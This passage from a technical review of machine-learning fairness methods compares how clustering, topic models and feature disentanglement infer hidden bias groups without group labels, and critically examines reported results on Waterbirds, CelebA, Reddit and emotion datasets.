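Sohoni and colleagues compared each group with the cluster that matched it best. Precision is the share of the cluster that belongs to the group, and recall is the share of the group that is in the cluster. GEORGE reached the precision and recall levels below in every run, except for the 8s, where it reached them in 80% of runs.

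| Group | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 5% | 19% | 91% |
| Landbirds on water | 5% | 33% | 93% |
| Blond men (CelebA) | 6% | 14% | 88% |
| Digit 8 (U-MNIST) | 1.2% | 54% | 74% |
| Benign lesions without a patch (ISIC) | 48% | 99% | 59% |

A recall of 91% means that the best cluster contained about 51 of the 56 waterbirds on land. With a precision of 19%, it also contained over 200 waterbirds on water. The cluster is very similar to the error set of Just Train Twice, which had 49 of the 56 among about 260 images.

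This similarity arises because GEORGE was close to being an error-based method on the two standard benchmarks, Waterbirds and CelebA. It clustered images by a single number, which measured each image's position relative to the model's decision boundary. Sohoni and colleagues say that this essentially picks the examples that the model got wrong or nearly wrong.

Clusters can match the true groups closely without improving performance on them. GEORGE split the lesions without a patch into clusters that together matched this group almost perfectly, but performance on the group didn't improve. Training with the true group labels didn't help either. The researchers suspect that these lesions are harder to classify.

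### Choosing an embedding

The clearest evidence that better clusters can help comes from Sohoni and colleagues, who replaced the ordinary model's features with those of BiT, a network pretrained on a very large image collection. On CelebA, precision for blond men rose from 14% to 93%, while recall fell from 88% to 68%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 53.7% to 87.3%, close to the 89.3% that group DRO achieved with true group labels.

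On the other three datasets, however, BiT's features gave worse results than the ordinary model's own. On the digits, they never produced a separate cluster for the 8s. The ordinary model had learned details of the task that BiT, a general-purpose network, had not.

A developer without group labels would have struggled to choose between the two. BiT's clusters had much lower silhouette scores on every dataset, so GEORGE's automatic selection would have rejected them even on CelebA, where they worked best. The researchers note that a small validation set with group labels could settle the choice, but the method would then need some group labels.

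The type of network also matters. A small convolutional network, which detects local patterns in an image, separated the digits in its features much better than a fully connected network did.

### Oversampling and weighting clusters

Developers can also use clusters to decide which examples to repeat or weight more heavily. *Fair Class Balancing* (Yan, Kao and Ferrara, 2020) uses clusters to guide oversampling, which adds examples of a rare class until the classes are balanced. Ordinary oversampling may add examples mainly from the largest group within the rare class. Oversampling by cluster can prevent this if the clusters match the groups.

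Seo, Lee and Han (2021), in *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes*, call the clusters pseudo-attributes, because each one stands in for a value of the unknown bias attribute. They train an ordinary model for about 100 passes through the data, cluster its features within each class, and then train a new model in which every example in cluster $k$ has the weight

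$$\omega_k = \frac{\text{average loss in cluster } k}{\text{number of examples in cluster } k}$$

The weights change during training as the losses change. In the example with eight photographs, the clusters from embedding A would have weights of 0.2/6 = 0.03 for the water photographs and 2.0/2 = 1 for the land photographs. Both clusters from embedding B would have a weight of 0.65/4 = 0.16.

Group DRO uses only each group's average loss, but this formula also uses cluster size. Seo and colleagues argue that training tends to neglect small clusters, and that this does the most harm when those clusters also have high losses.

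The experiments tested the method on 22 tasks from CelebA, such as recognising pale skin or a double chin, with sex as the bias attribute in every task.

| Task | Ordinary training | Pseudo-attributes | Group DRO with true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 41.0% | 82.5% | 87.9% |
| Arched eyebrows | 34.8% | 54.4% | 69.4% |
| Heavy make-up | 17.4% | 39.8% | 21.4% |
| Necklace | 2.7% | 41.9% | 24.3% |
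| Average of 22 tasks | 39.9% | 69.8% | 69.7% |

The method improved worst-group accuracy on all 22 tasks, so its gains are harder to explain away than a gain on one task. It matched group DRO on average. The evidence that the clusters correspond to men and women is weaker. It comes from a plot of a hair-colour model's features, in which the points within each of the two majority groups, blond women and men with other hair colours, lay close together.

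Learning from Failure averaged only 21.9% in this comparison. It scored 34.2% on blond hair, but 77.2% on the same task in the Just Train Twice experiments, so scores from different papers are again hard to compare.

### Clusters as proxies for sex or race

The same method can produce labels for an unrecorded protected attribute. In *Practical Bias Mitigation through Proxy Sensitive Attribute Label Generation*, Chaudhari, Pandey and colleagues (2023) removed sex from the Adult dataset. They then trained an autoencoder, which compresses the remaining features and restores them, and a transformer, which fills in hidden fields. An extra loss term discouraged the embeddings from simply reflecting income.

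They then divided the people into two clusters with each of three algorithms, which gave six combinations of embedding and clustering. They used the clusters in place of sex in adversarial training and in Fair Mixup, a method that interpolates between groups, and tested the results with the true labels. Below, the parity gap is the difference between men and women in how often the model predicts a high income. The odds gap is the average difference in their false positive and false negative rates.

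| Labels used in training | Fair Mixup, parity gap | Fair Mixup, odds gap | Adversarial, parity gap | Adversarial, odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True sex labels | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Clusters, best to worst | 0.07–0.16 | 0.05–0.09 | 0.05–0.16 | 0.01–0.09 |

Without mitigation, the parity gap was 0.20 and the odds gap was 0.11. All six sets of clusters reduced both. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that clusters can replace the true labels. But adversarial training with the true labels barely changed the parity gap, while every set of clusters reduced it more. Clusters can't carry more information about sex than the true labels, so the difference is probably due more to a weak baseline than to the quality of the clusters.

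They measured how well the clusters match sex indirectly, by training one linear classifier to predict the cluster from the embedding and another to predict sex, then comparing the classifiers' weights. The cosine similarity was 0.25 for sex and 0.02 for income, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The clusters were therefore more closely related to sex than to income, but the link was weak. The researchers say that the best embedding and clustering algorithm depend on the dataset, and a developer without the true labels couldn't tell which of the six combinations was best.

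In *Everybody Needs Good Neighbours*, Han and colleagues (2023) group examples using both their similarity and the model's errors. Their method separates neighbourhoods that the model fits poorly from those it fits well, and a supervised method then makes the model fairer between the two. A single mislabelled example should therefore have little effect if the model fits its neighbours well, but many similar examples with high losses form a poorly fitted neighbourhood.

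On five datasets of text and structured data, Han and colleagues found that the inferred labels correlated with the hidden demographic data. The method beat all the unsupervised baselines and was competitive with supervised methods.

### Splitting each class in two

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 replace general-purpose clustering with a simple rule that divides each class into typical and atypical examples. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, compute the average embedding of each class. If an example is closer to another class's average than to its own, they put it in the minority set. A waterbird on land, for instance, may be closer to the landbird average.

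The method, called NSF, uses the two sets to estimate what the class average would be without the spurious correlation. Suppose one number in the embedding is +1 for water and −1 for land. If 95% of waterbirds are over water, their average is 0.9, but the average of the two sets' own averages is 0, which favours neither background. NSF learns to rescale each number in the embedding so that examples move closer to these balanced averages, which shrinks the numbers that mainly reflect the background. It then retrains the last layer on equal amounts of data from the two sets.

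Li and colleagues prove that the rule finds the true groups in a simple model of the data if the spurious feature is strong enough. Let $\rho$ be the share of examples that follow the spurious correlation and $B$ the strength of the spurious feature relative to the true signal. Their condition simplifies to

$$(2\rho - 1)B^2 > 1$$

$B$ must exceed 1.05 when $\rho = 0.95$ and 2.24 when $\rho = 0.6$. If the feature is weaker than that, no example crosses to the other class's side and the minority set is empty. The researchers acknowledge that their method may not work for weak biases.

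NSF reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.1% on Waterbirds, but 74.0% when random sets replaced the inferred ones, so the inferred sets carried useful information. However, NSF fits its correction on the validation data, which are balanced in Waterbirds. CelebA's validation data have about the same mix of groups as its training data, so NSF's 84.3% there is a fairer test.

In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) split each class into an "easy" node for examples the model classifies correctly and a "hard" node for the rest. The model then learns to predict the node as well as the class, and the process can repeat to form a tree. The resulting neural classification tree (NCT) also assigns new images to nodes, so a user can see whether the model treats an image as typical.

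They calculate how pure the hard nodes should be after one split. If the initial model's prediction differs from the one the spurious attribute suggests with probability $\epsilon$, the share of bias-conflicting examples among its errors is

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

Small departures from the assumption make the hard nodes much less pure. For Waterbirds, with $\rho = 0.95$, their purity is 72% if $\epsilon = 0.02$ but only 32% if $\epsilon = 0.1$.

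The hard nodes captured 82% of landbirds on water, 74% of waterbirds on land and 73% of blond men. These figures measure recall, not precision. The easy node kept 74% of blond women, and men are only 6% of blond people in the training data. If the other blond women all went to the hard node, only about 15% of that node would be men. GEORGE's best cluster had a similar precision of 14%, but NCT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 86.1% and GEORGE's was 53.7%, so how a method uses its inferred groups can apparently matter as much as their purity.

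Garg and colleagues tuned NCT without group labels, using its accuracy on the worst inferred group. NCT didn't help on every dataset. On U-MNIST, its worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, about the same as ordinary training's 93.9%.

In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measure how much closer each example is to its own class's average than to the other class's, and split the data at the median. They treat the two halves as environments and train the model to make similar predictions in both. They then refit the last layer on validation data with group labels, so ProME still needs group labels, though not on the training data.

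In the Waterbirds example, 68% of the images in the lower half were bias-conflicting, compared with 1% in the upper half. These appear to be test images, half of which are bias-conflicting. Only 5% of the training images are bias-conflicting, so even a perfect split at the median would produce a lower half that is 10% bias-conflicting.

ProME's final accuracy is also a poor measure of how much its environments help. Four versions of the method scored between 69.0% and 81.2% on the worst group of Waterbirds before the last layer was refitted, and between 90.3% and 91.6% afterwards. One of them had no penalty for differences between the environments and still reached 90.7%. Most of the final accuracy seems to come from the group-labelled validation data.

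### Combining several embeddings

In *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), who also developed NSF, try to avoid relying on one embedding. Their method, CHORD, uses several pretrained networks, each of which provides a split of every class. They call the approach cross-view consensus, but a split doesn't need majority support.

CHORD tests each split on the features of the model it is trying to correct. It suppresses the features that differ between the split's two parts and checks whether untypical examples move back towards their own class. If they do, CHORD gives them more weight when it retrains the last layer. An example gains weight when more than one split supports it. CHORD needs the extra networks only during training.

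| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | None | 91.1% | 84.3% |
| NCT | None | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| CHORD | None | 93.1% | 89.1% |
| ProME | In validation data, to refit the last layer and select the model | 93.1% | 89.3% |
| Last-layer retraining alone | In validation data, to refit the last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Like NSF, CHORD fits its correction on the validation data, so its Waterbirds result has the same advantage.

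On CelebA, replacing the splits from all six pretrained networks with random ones lowered worst-group accuracy from 89.1% to 75.3%. That is below the 84.3% that Li and colleagues obtained from the model's own split alone, so the other networks' splits must have contained relevant information, though the result doesn't show how closely they matched the true groups. In a separate test, adding one random split to the model's own raised accuracy from 82.4% to between 83.2% and 83.8%, so a small gain from an extra network doesn't prove that its split is meaningful.

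CHORD also improved results for several attributes at once. The researchers tested it on recordings of actors expressing emotions, grouping the speakers in five ways: by sex, by race, by two divisions of age, and by sex and race together. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over the five groupings, rose from 59.6% to 67.0%. Group DRO models trained separately for each attribute averaged 59.2%, though the researchers hadn't tuned them.

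### The number of clusters and very small groups

With too few clusters, a small group is merged into a larger one. Sohoni and colleagues found that standard algorithms often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. GEORGE therefore tries two to ten clusters per class, chooses the number with the best silhouette score, and splits each cluster into five smaller ones. It keeps a smaller cluster only if it is better separated than before and contains enough examples.

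Using too many clusters is also harmful. When the researchers fixed the number of clusters per class on U-MNIST, worst-group accuracy changed as follows:

| Clusters per class | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 95.0% | 96.3% | 95.9% | 94.4% | 90.8% |

With 100 clusters, the result was worse than the 93.9% from ordinary training. Many of the clusters were probably fragments with no particular meaning, and group DRO gives the most weight to whichever fragment has the highest loss.

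Pooling small groups can work better than finding each one separately. Garg and colleagues used a dataset of digits with five classes and five colours, in which 99.5% of the training images had their class's usual colour, leaving about 13 images for each of the 20 unusual combinations. NCT put 84% of these unusual images into the hard node for their class, whatever their colour, and raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 72.9%. However, NCT merges a hard node with its easy neighbour if it has too few examples, which could erase a very small group.

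Wrong labels make small groups even harder to find, because mislabelled examples can form their own cluster. When modified to discard small clusters, GEORGE still outperformed ordinary training on U-MNIST and ISIC, as long as each class had fewer wrong labels than examples in its smallest group. Sohoni and colleagues didn't test this on Waterbirds, where the smallest group makes up only about 1% of the training data. They suggest discarding poorly performing clusters that are smaller than the rarest real group, but a developer would have to know how rare that group is.

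## Experiments that use topic models to find unknown bias in text

Most of the clustering experiments above used images. For text, researchers often use topic models instead. A developer can read the words that define each topic, so topics are easier to check than clusters of image features.

### What a topic model does

The best-known topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a probability distribution over words. If $\theta_{dk}$ is the share of topic $k$ in document $d$, and $\beta_{kw}$ is the probability of word $w$ in that topic, then

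$$P(w \mid d) = \sum_k \theta_{dk}\,\beta_{kw}$$

Suppose a post is 70% about medicine and 30% about schools. If "mandate" has a probability of 0.001 in the medicine topic and 0.04 in the school topic, its probability in this post is $0.7 \times 0.001 + 0.3 \times 0.04 = 0.0127$. The fitting procedure uses only the texts and searches for topics and shares that make the observed words probable. The topics have no names, so a person has to read each topic's most probable words and decide what it is about.

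BERTopic, a newer method, turns each text into an embedding with a pretrained language model and clusters the embeddings. It doesn't require choosing the number of topics in advance, but it can leave many texts without a topic.

### Topics in place of group labels

The methods in this section use the adversarial training described earlier, but the adversary is trained to predict a text's inferred topic instead of its group label. This relies on the assumptions that the bias correlates with the topic and that the model doesn't need the topic for its task.

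In *Discovering and Controlling for Latent Confounds in Text Classification*, Landeiro, Tran and Culotta (2019) look for topics whose relationship with the task label changes between the training data and the test data. For example, posts about vaccines might be mostly angry in one year and mostly neutral in another. They use a neural topic model to find candidate confounds that differ between the two datasets, so a developer needs texts from the setting where the model will be used. They report better results than a leading method for adapting models to new data, and results competitive with those obtained when the confounds are known.

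### Guessing a writer's native language

In *Topics to Avoid*, Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019) studied models that predict a writer's native language from their English. These models should learn from style, such as the writer's use of prepositions. They trained an ordinary classifier on about 260,000 Reddit posts by speakers of ten languages. It correctly classified 52.5% of new posts from the same forums, which were about Europe, but only 25.7% of posts from unrelated forums. The words most strongly linked to each language were mostly geographical, such as "Helsinki" for Finnish.

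Kumar and colleagues had two doubts about LDA. Its topics leave out some topical information, and they can include features of style that really do reveal a writer's native language. They therefore built topics from log-odds scores. The score $lo(w,y)$ is high if speakers of language $y$ use the word $w$ unusually often. A text $x$ with words $w_1, \dots, w_n$ then gets a share for each language:

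$$t_y(x) \propto P(y)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid y), \qquad P(w \mid y) \propto \sigma(lo(w,y))$$

Suppose there are only two languages, equally common in the data, and "Stockholm" is three times as probable for Swedish speakers as for Greek speakers. If a post contains "Stockholm" once and its other words are equally probable for both, the post is 75% "Swedish" and 25% "Greek".

These topics crudely predict the task label from single words. Removing them makes sense if the most predictive words are superficial, as country names are here. In a model that detects anger, the same procedure might remove useful words such as "hate" and "furious".

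The encoder $h$ turns each text into a representation, from which the classifier $c$ predicts the language and the adversary predicts the topic shares $t_i$. The encoder and classifier minimise

$$\min_{c,h} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\text{CE}\big(c(h(x_i)),y_i\big) + \text{CE}\big(\text{adv}^*(h(x_i)),\,U_K\big)\Big]$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error, and $\text{adv}^*$ is the best adversary for the current encoder. $U_K$ gives each of the $K$ topics an equal share, so the second term pushes the adversary towards having no idea what the topic is.

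Training alternates between the encoder and the adversary. At first, the encoder stopped the adversary from predicting the topics in each round, but only by storing them in a different form, which the adversary could learn to decode in the next round. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) describes the same problem with demographic attributes. The adversary did no better than chance during training, but a new classifier trained afterwards did much better. To address this problem, Kumar and colleagues trained a new adversary in every round and kept the old ones. At each step, the encoder is trained against one chosen at random from this pool, which leaves it fewer ways to store the topics undetected.

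They also tested the method on essays written for the TOEFL, an English exam, by speakers of eleven languages. The essays answer eight prompts. The researchers left one prompt's essays out of training at a time and tested the model on them. They chose the number of training rounds using validation data, and used the prompt labels only to divide the essays.

| Method | TOEFL, same prompts | TOEFL, new prompt | Reddit, same forums | Reddit, other forums |
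|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.0% | 58.3% | 52.5% | 25.7% |
| Log-odds topics, pool of adversaries | 61.9% | 60.4% | 48.8% | 22.9% |
| LDA topics, pool of adversaries | 59.1% | 50.1% | 46.2% | 21.9% |
| Log-odds topics, gradient reversal | 12.7% | 13.6% | 22.5% | 15.7% |

Gradient reversal, a common form of adversarial training with a single adversary, barely learned the TOEFL task, where random guessing would score 9%. With a pool of adversaries, removing log-odds topics raised the score on new prompts by 2.1 points, but removing LDA topics made the model 8.2 points worse than ordinary training. Whether removing topics helped therefore depended on how they were chosen.

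Removing topics didn't help on Reddit. This is easy to miss in the paper because Kumar and colleagues give the 25.7% figure when they introduce the problem, and later compare their method only with other ways of avoiding topics.

The method made the model rely less on country names. When the researchers hid the 20 words most strongly linked to each language, accuracy on the same forums fell by 19.7 points for the ordinary classifier and by 10.1 for theirs. The words their model attended to most were "the", "in" and "to", although a second analysis showed that it still used "Greece" and "Romania".

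It probably didn't help because country names are useful in other forums too. Swedes, for example, apparently mention Sweden wherever they post. Hiding the 20 words lowered the ordinary classifier's accuracy on those forums from 25.7% to 21.0%, about the same as the 21.6% for Kumar and colleagues' model. Someone studying writing style may still prefer their model, but the correlation it removed wasn't spurious on these forums.

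### Mistaking a topic for anger

Mowery used topics to stop a classifier from treating pandemic vocabulary as a sign of anger. The data were sentences from Reddit posts about COVID-19, written between December 2019 and November 2021. Mowery didn't find sentences by searching for emotional words, because that would have favoured obvious expressions of anger. The annotator labelled 3,477 of the 20,043 sentences as angry and also marked the 263 easily misread ones mentioned earlier, which Mowery calls "bias-prone".

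BERTopic found 50 topics, including a miscellaneous one, in 113,438 unlabelled sentences. Mowery then reduced these to a single yes-or-no label, which records whether a sentence has any recognisable topic. The classifier consists of a pretrained language model, which both tasks share, and two small networks called heads, one for anger and one for topic. Training repeats three steps:

1. Train the shared part and the anger head to recognise anger.
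2. Hold both fixed and train the topic head to tell whether a sentence has a topic.
3. Hold both heads fixed and train the shared part on the same sentences with the topic labels swapped, so that the topic head gives wrong answers.

The topic examples come mainly from topics that often occur with anger. To avoid overrating small topics, Mowery uses the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the share of angry sentences. For example, a topic with 80 angry sentences out of 200 counts as 33% angry, and one with 2 out of 5 counts as 7%, although 40% of the sentences are angry in both.

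The table shows the results for the simpler of two network designs. F1 combines precision and recall for angry sentences into one score between 0 and 1. Masking means replacing 1,029 hand-picked words with "it".

| Method | F1 | Accuracy on bias-prone sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary training with masking | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Topic removal | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Topic removal with masking | 0.58 | 0.57 |

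In the other design, topic removal raised accuracy on bias-prone sentences from 0.31 to 0.60 and F1 from 0.60 to 0.63. Mowery used the same weight for the topic steps in all experiments and describes no tuning on bias-prone sentences.

The paper reports 263 bias-prone sentences among the 4,009 test sentences, but 263 is also the total for the whole dataset before Mowery split it. A random fifth would contain about 53. If the test used all 263, around 30 of them were probably also in the training data, which would have made the test easier for every method. With only 53, the margin of error on each accuracy would be about 13 points, and the improvement would still be too large to attribute to chance.

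A bigger problem is that none of the bias-prone sentences is angry, so a classifier can improve its accuracy on them by predicting anger less often. F1 rules out only extreme cases of this. A classifier with precision 0.50 and recall 0.78 has an F1 of 0.61, while one with precision 0.70 and recall 0.51 has an F1 of 0.59 but would flag fewer than half as many sentences. Mowery doesn't report precision and recall separately, or test whether a stricter threshold on the ordinary classifier would do as well.

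One annotator also assigned all the labels, so there's no measure of how often a second person would agree about which sentences a biased reader would misread. The same annotator chose the words to mask.

Swapping the topic labels is also a questionable way to remove information, because anyone can recover the topics from a topic head that is always wrong by reversing its answers. Kumar and colleagues avoid this by pushing the adversary towards giving every topic equal probability. Mowery's second step retrains the topic head, which should help, but the paper doesn't test whether a new classifier could still recover the topics. Mowery doesn't aim to remove all topic information, since some of it may be useful.

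UnToLD has a similar weakness. *Unsupervised Topic-based Lexical Debias* describes it as a network with two outputs, one for the task label and one for the topic shares. Its loss has the form

$$L = a\,\text{CE}(\hat{y},y) + \frac{b}{\text{MSE}(\hat{t},t)}$$

where MSE is the mean squared error of the predicted topic shares $\hat{t}$, and $a$ and $b$ are weights. The loss falls as the topic predictions get worse. If the true share of a topic is 0.9, the network can do well by predicting 0.1, which it can only do reliably if it still knows the topic. In adversarial training, a failed prediction is better evidence because the adversary has tried to get it right. UnToLD's project page gives no test results.

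### When the topic is part of the answer

Topic and emotion are hard to separate in texts about death. Wegge and Klinger (2023), in *Topic Bias in Emotion Classification*, give the example "I organized the service for my aunt's funeral." The writer may well feel proud, but a model trained on many sad texts about funerals might predict sadness.

They used BERTopic to find topics in several collections of text and confirmed that some topics were associated with particular emotions. In ISEAR, a collection of personal accounts of emotional events, death was associated with sadness and accidents with fear. They then left each topic out of training in turn and tested the classifier on it. They did this with and without gradient reversal, which was used to remove topic information. The table shows F1 scores out of 100.

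| Collection | Topics seen in training, ordinary training | New topic, ordinary training | New topic, topic removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISEAR (personal accounts) | 68 | 59 | 65 |
| enISEAR (personal accounts) | 74 | 69 | 68 |
| crowd-enVENT (personal accounts) | 55 | 51 | 54 |
| Tales (fairy tales) | 85 | 84 | 82 |
| SSEC (political tweets) | 47 | 46 | 23 |

Topic removal helped most on ISEAR, which had the largest gap in scores between old and new topics. The political tweets had almost no gap, and removal halved the score. Wegge and Klinger think the classifier relied so heavily on topic in the tweets that removing it left too little other evidence of emotion. The average over all five datasets fell from 62 to 58, but without the tweets it would have risen from about 66 to 67. The tweets cover subjects such as abortion and Donald Trump, so they are the closest of the five datasets to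 the heated discussions that Mowery studied.

Leaving out the texts about death made the ordinary ISEAR classifier worse on every topic. It predicted joy for an account of a close friend's unexpected death, perhaps because it had learned to link friends with happy texts about love. With topic removal, it correctly predicted sadness. This is evidence that removal can help with an unfamiliar topic, but it doesn't test the funeral example, where the model has seen too many sad texts about the same topic.

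Removing topics can also hurt accuracy when people leave their feelings unstated. Suppose 90 of 100 texts about death express sadness and ten express pride. If 30 of the sad texts only report the event, as "My grandfather died in March" does, a model that ignores the topic has almost no evidence for classifying those 30. Ignoring the topic can improve its predictions on at most the ten proud texts. Wegge and Klinger found this problem when predicting how people judged an event, such as whether they felt in control of it. Removing topics lowered the average F1 on new topics from 66 to 51, because much of the evidence was in the topic.

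Mowery raises the same example and adds that the bias can also go in the opposite direction. People often write about death with enjoyment when they discuss murder mysteries and video games. Mowery suggests choosing which topics to remove based on the texts the classifier will process. But this requires a developer to know in advance which topics cause bias, and the method was meant to work without that knowledge.

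### Searching for bias in comments

Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Implicit Gender Bias*, used Kumar and colleagues' adversary to find biased comments instead of correcting a model. They trained a classifier to predict whether a Facebook comment was addressed to a man or a woman. If the classifier still predicts the gender with high confidence after they remove innocent explanations, the comment may be biased. The method doesn't need comments labeled as biased, but training uses the gender of the person addressed, so it is not unsupervised in the sense used here.

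They removed three innocent explanations. First, women and men may write about different things, so they matched each post with one by someone of the other gender that was equally likely to come from a woman, and dropped comments on posts without a match. Second, they replaced words such as "woman" and "man" with neutral ones. Third, they used the adversary to remove clues to who the person was. For example, their data included nine female tennis players and one male one, so a classifier could learn to associate "tennis" with women. Here each person gets a log-odds topic, as each language did before.

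Comments on public figures such as actresses focused on appearance, with words like "beautiful". Comments on politicians were more mixed and referred to both strength and family.

The accuracy figures are weak evidence that the adversary helped. On comments to people who were not in the training data, it raised accuracy from 63.8% to 65.1% for public figures and from 73.2% to 77.1% for politicians. But 64.1% of the public-figure comments were to women and 82% of the politician comments were to men, so always guessing the more common gender would score about as well for public figures and better for politicians.

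Field and Tsvetkov also tested whether the classifier could distinguish 704 reports of sexist slights from 900 reports of other slights, such as racist ones, without training on either. The version trained on comments to politicians, without the adversary or matching, had the best accuracy at 64.2%, compared with 56.1% for always answering "other". The classifier had therefore learned something about sexist language, but adding the adversary lowered its accuracy to 61.5%.

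### Bias that vocabulary doesn't reveal

A topic model can only find a bias that shows up as a difference between topics. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), a study of online relationship advice, reports that LDA and BERTopic each produced two coarse clusters. People describe infidelity and controlling behaviour in much the same words, even though the events differ. Six language models gave the posts 930 different labels, which another model merged into 70 categories. But the six agreed on a post's main topic only 17.8% of the time, so replacing the topic model doesn't guarantee stable groups. *UNMASK* (2026) also uses a language model, but to propose the spurious features directly.

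Topic is also a known shortcut for models that identify authors, because authors tend to write about the same topics repeatedly. *Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation* (2025) notes that existing remedies, including topic models, depend on language-specific tools, which limits their use for low-resource languages.

Other recent work uses linear edits to remove unwanted information from embeddings. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) removes information about a text's source or language, but requires source or language labels for each text. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) presents a method that works without topic labels for steering vectors, which researchers add to a language model's internal activity to bring out a concept. When about 90% of the examples used to build the vectors came from one topic, a standard method's score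 fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The new method scored 0.543, close to the 0.583 from an edit that used topic labels. It still needs labels for the concept, and the test covered only ten concepts.

### Can inferred factors replace unmeasured ones?

Researchers in causal inference have argued over a similar idea. A confounder is something that affects both a supposed cause and its outcome. In *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, Wang and Blei (2018) proposed a method called the deconfounder for cases where there are many possible causes and nobody has measured the confounders. Their example is estimating how much each actor adds to a film's revenue. Genre is a confounder because certain actors tend to appear in action films, which also tend to earn more.

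The deconfounder first fits a factor model to the casts, which explains why some actors often appear together. LDA is one of the models it can use. It then infers a hidden factor $z$ for each film, which might resemble genre, and adjusts for $z$ when estimating each actor's effect. The factor model should make the causes $a_1, \dots, a_m$ independent of one another once $z$ is known:

$$P(a_1,\dots,a_m \mid z) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} P(a_j \mid z)$$

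Wang and Blei argued that a confounder affecting several actors would make their appearances depend on one another. If adjusting for $z$ removes that dependence, no such confounder can remain. Developers can check how well the factor model fits, but they must still assume that no unmeasured confounder affects only one actor.

Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019), in *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"*, called this premise incorrect. Their later note, *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2020), gives a small example, which the table restates using films. Each row represents a quarter of all films, and the last column shows whether those films would succeed regardless of their cast.

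| Actor 1 appears | Actor 2 appears | Would succeed with any cast |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No |

The two actors' appearances are independent, so there is no correlation for the factor model to capture. Each actor's appearances are unrelated to the film's prospects on their own, but the two together predict success perfectly, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that hiring exactly one of them makes a film succeed.

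Wang and Blei (2019) replied that the paper had no foundational errors. They said that their results also require the causes to determine the hidden factor, which is possible as the number of causes grows to infinity. In 2020 they proposed two new assumptions. Ogburn and colleagues agreed that these assumptions were enough for a factor model to control for confounding, but said that the assumptions made some of the original theorems meaningless. For example, if the cast fully determines $z$, it makes no sense to ask what a film would earn with the same cast and a different $z$.

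Grimmer, Knox and Stewart (2020), in *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models*, proved that under the deconfounder's assumptions, an ordinary regression on the causes alone also approaches the right answer as the number of causes grows. The deconfounder estimates its hidden factor from the causes, so the factor adds no information. They repeated every deconfounder analysis they could get data for and found that the method didn't consistently beat ordinary regression. In the film data, both methods implied that the comic-book writer Stan Lee's brief cameos had earned $15.5 billion. Adjusting for the films' budgets gave far more reasonable results.

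Topic-based debiasing has the same limitation. The topics come from the same words the classifier uses, so they contain no new information about which correlations are spurious. A topic model can fit the words very well even when the topic matters to the task, much as the factor model fits the casts in the two-actor example. *The Confounder Trap* (2026), which uses LDA-style topics as confounders in causal studies of text, separates out the topics that express the treatment being studied. A debiasing method would likewise have to separate topics that express anger from those that only accompany it.

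Debiasing has a different goal from the deconfounder, so the objections to the deconfounder don't prove that topic removal fails. A developer who debiases a classifier wants it to work well on certain texts, and can measure this with a labelled test set. The deconfounder is meant to estimate causal effects, such as the effect of casting an actor, which are much harder to check.

Recent work on the deconfounder adds further assumptions. Raykov, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinkage priors for Bayesian Substitute Confounders*, say that having many causes is generally not enough to determine their effects without extra variables or restrictions on the outcome. They favour simple factors that several causes share, because a very flexible model can copy the causes. In a study of Alzheimer's disease, their factors recovered much of the adjustment that researchers got from measuring spinal fluid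 biomarkers. *Spatiotemporal Proximal Causal Inference under Hidden Confounding and Interference* (2026) likewise concludes that deconfounder methods generally lack guarantees unless researchers assume a particular form for the relationships involved.

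## Experiments on separating and removing features inside a model

Topic removal trains a model's whole representation against an adversary. The methods in this section look for individual features inside a model, such as one that responds to water in the background, and then separate, rebalance or delete them. To identify the unwanted features, some methods use a statistic, others a person's judgment or a second model.

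### Giving each factor its own number

A disentangled representation has a separate number for each factor that varies in the data. Models can't learn one from unlabelled images without extra assumptions, but in practice some representations come closer to this ideal than others.

In *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019) tested whether representations that better separate the factors behind an image, such as an object's shape and colour, also lead to fairer predictions. They used 12,600 models trained with six unsupervised methods on seven image datasets of simple shapes, cars and toys. For each model, they chose one factor as the target and another as the sensitive factor, then trained a predictor of the target on 10,000 labelled examples, without labels for the sensitive factor. Repeating this for every pair of factors gave more than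 90,000 predictors.

Their measure of unfairness is the average violation of demographic parity:

$$\text{unfairness}(\hat{y}) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s} TV\big(p(\hat{y}),\, p(\hat{y} \mid s)\big)$$

For a yes-or-no prediction, the total variation distance $TV$ is the difference in how often the prediction is yes. If a predictor outputs yes for 70% of red objects and 50% of blue ones, and the two colours are equally common, the overall rate is 60% and the unfairness is 10%. In the experiments, the unfairness reached 15–25% on five of the seven datasets.

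Five of the six existing disentanglement measures that the researchers tested were correlated with lower unfairness on all seven datasets. The correlation was strongest for DCI Disentanglement, which checks whether each number in the representation is useful for predicting only one factor. The exception was Modularity, which checks something similar using a different statistic.

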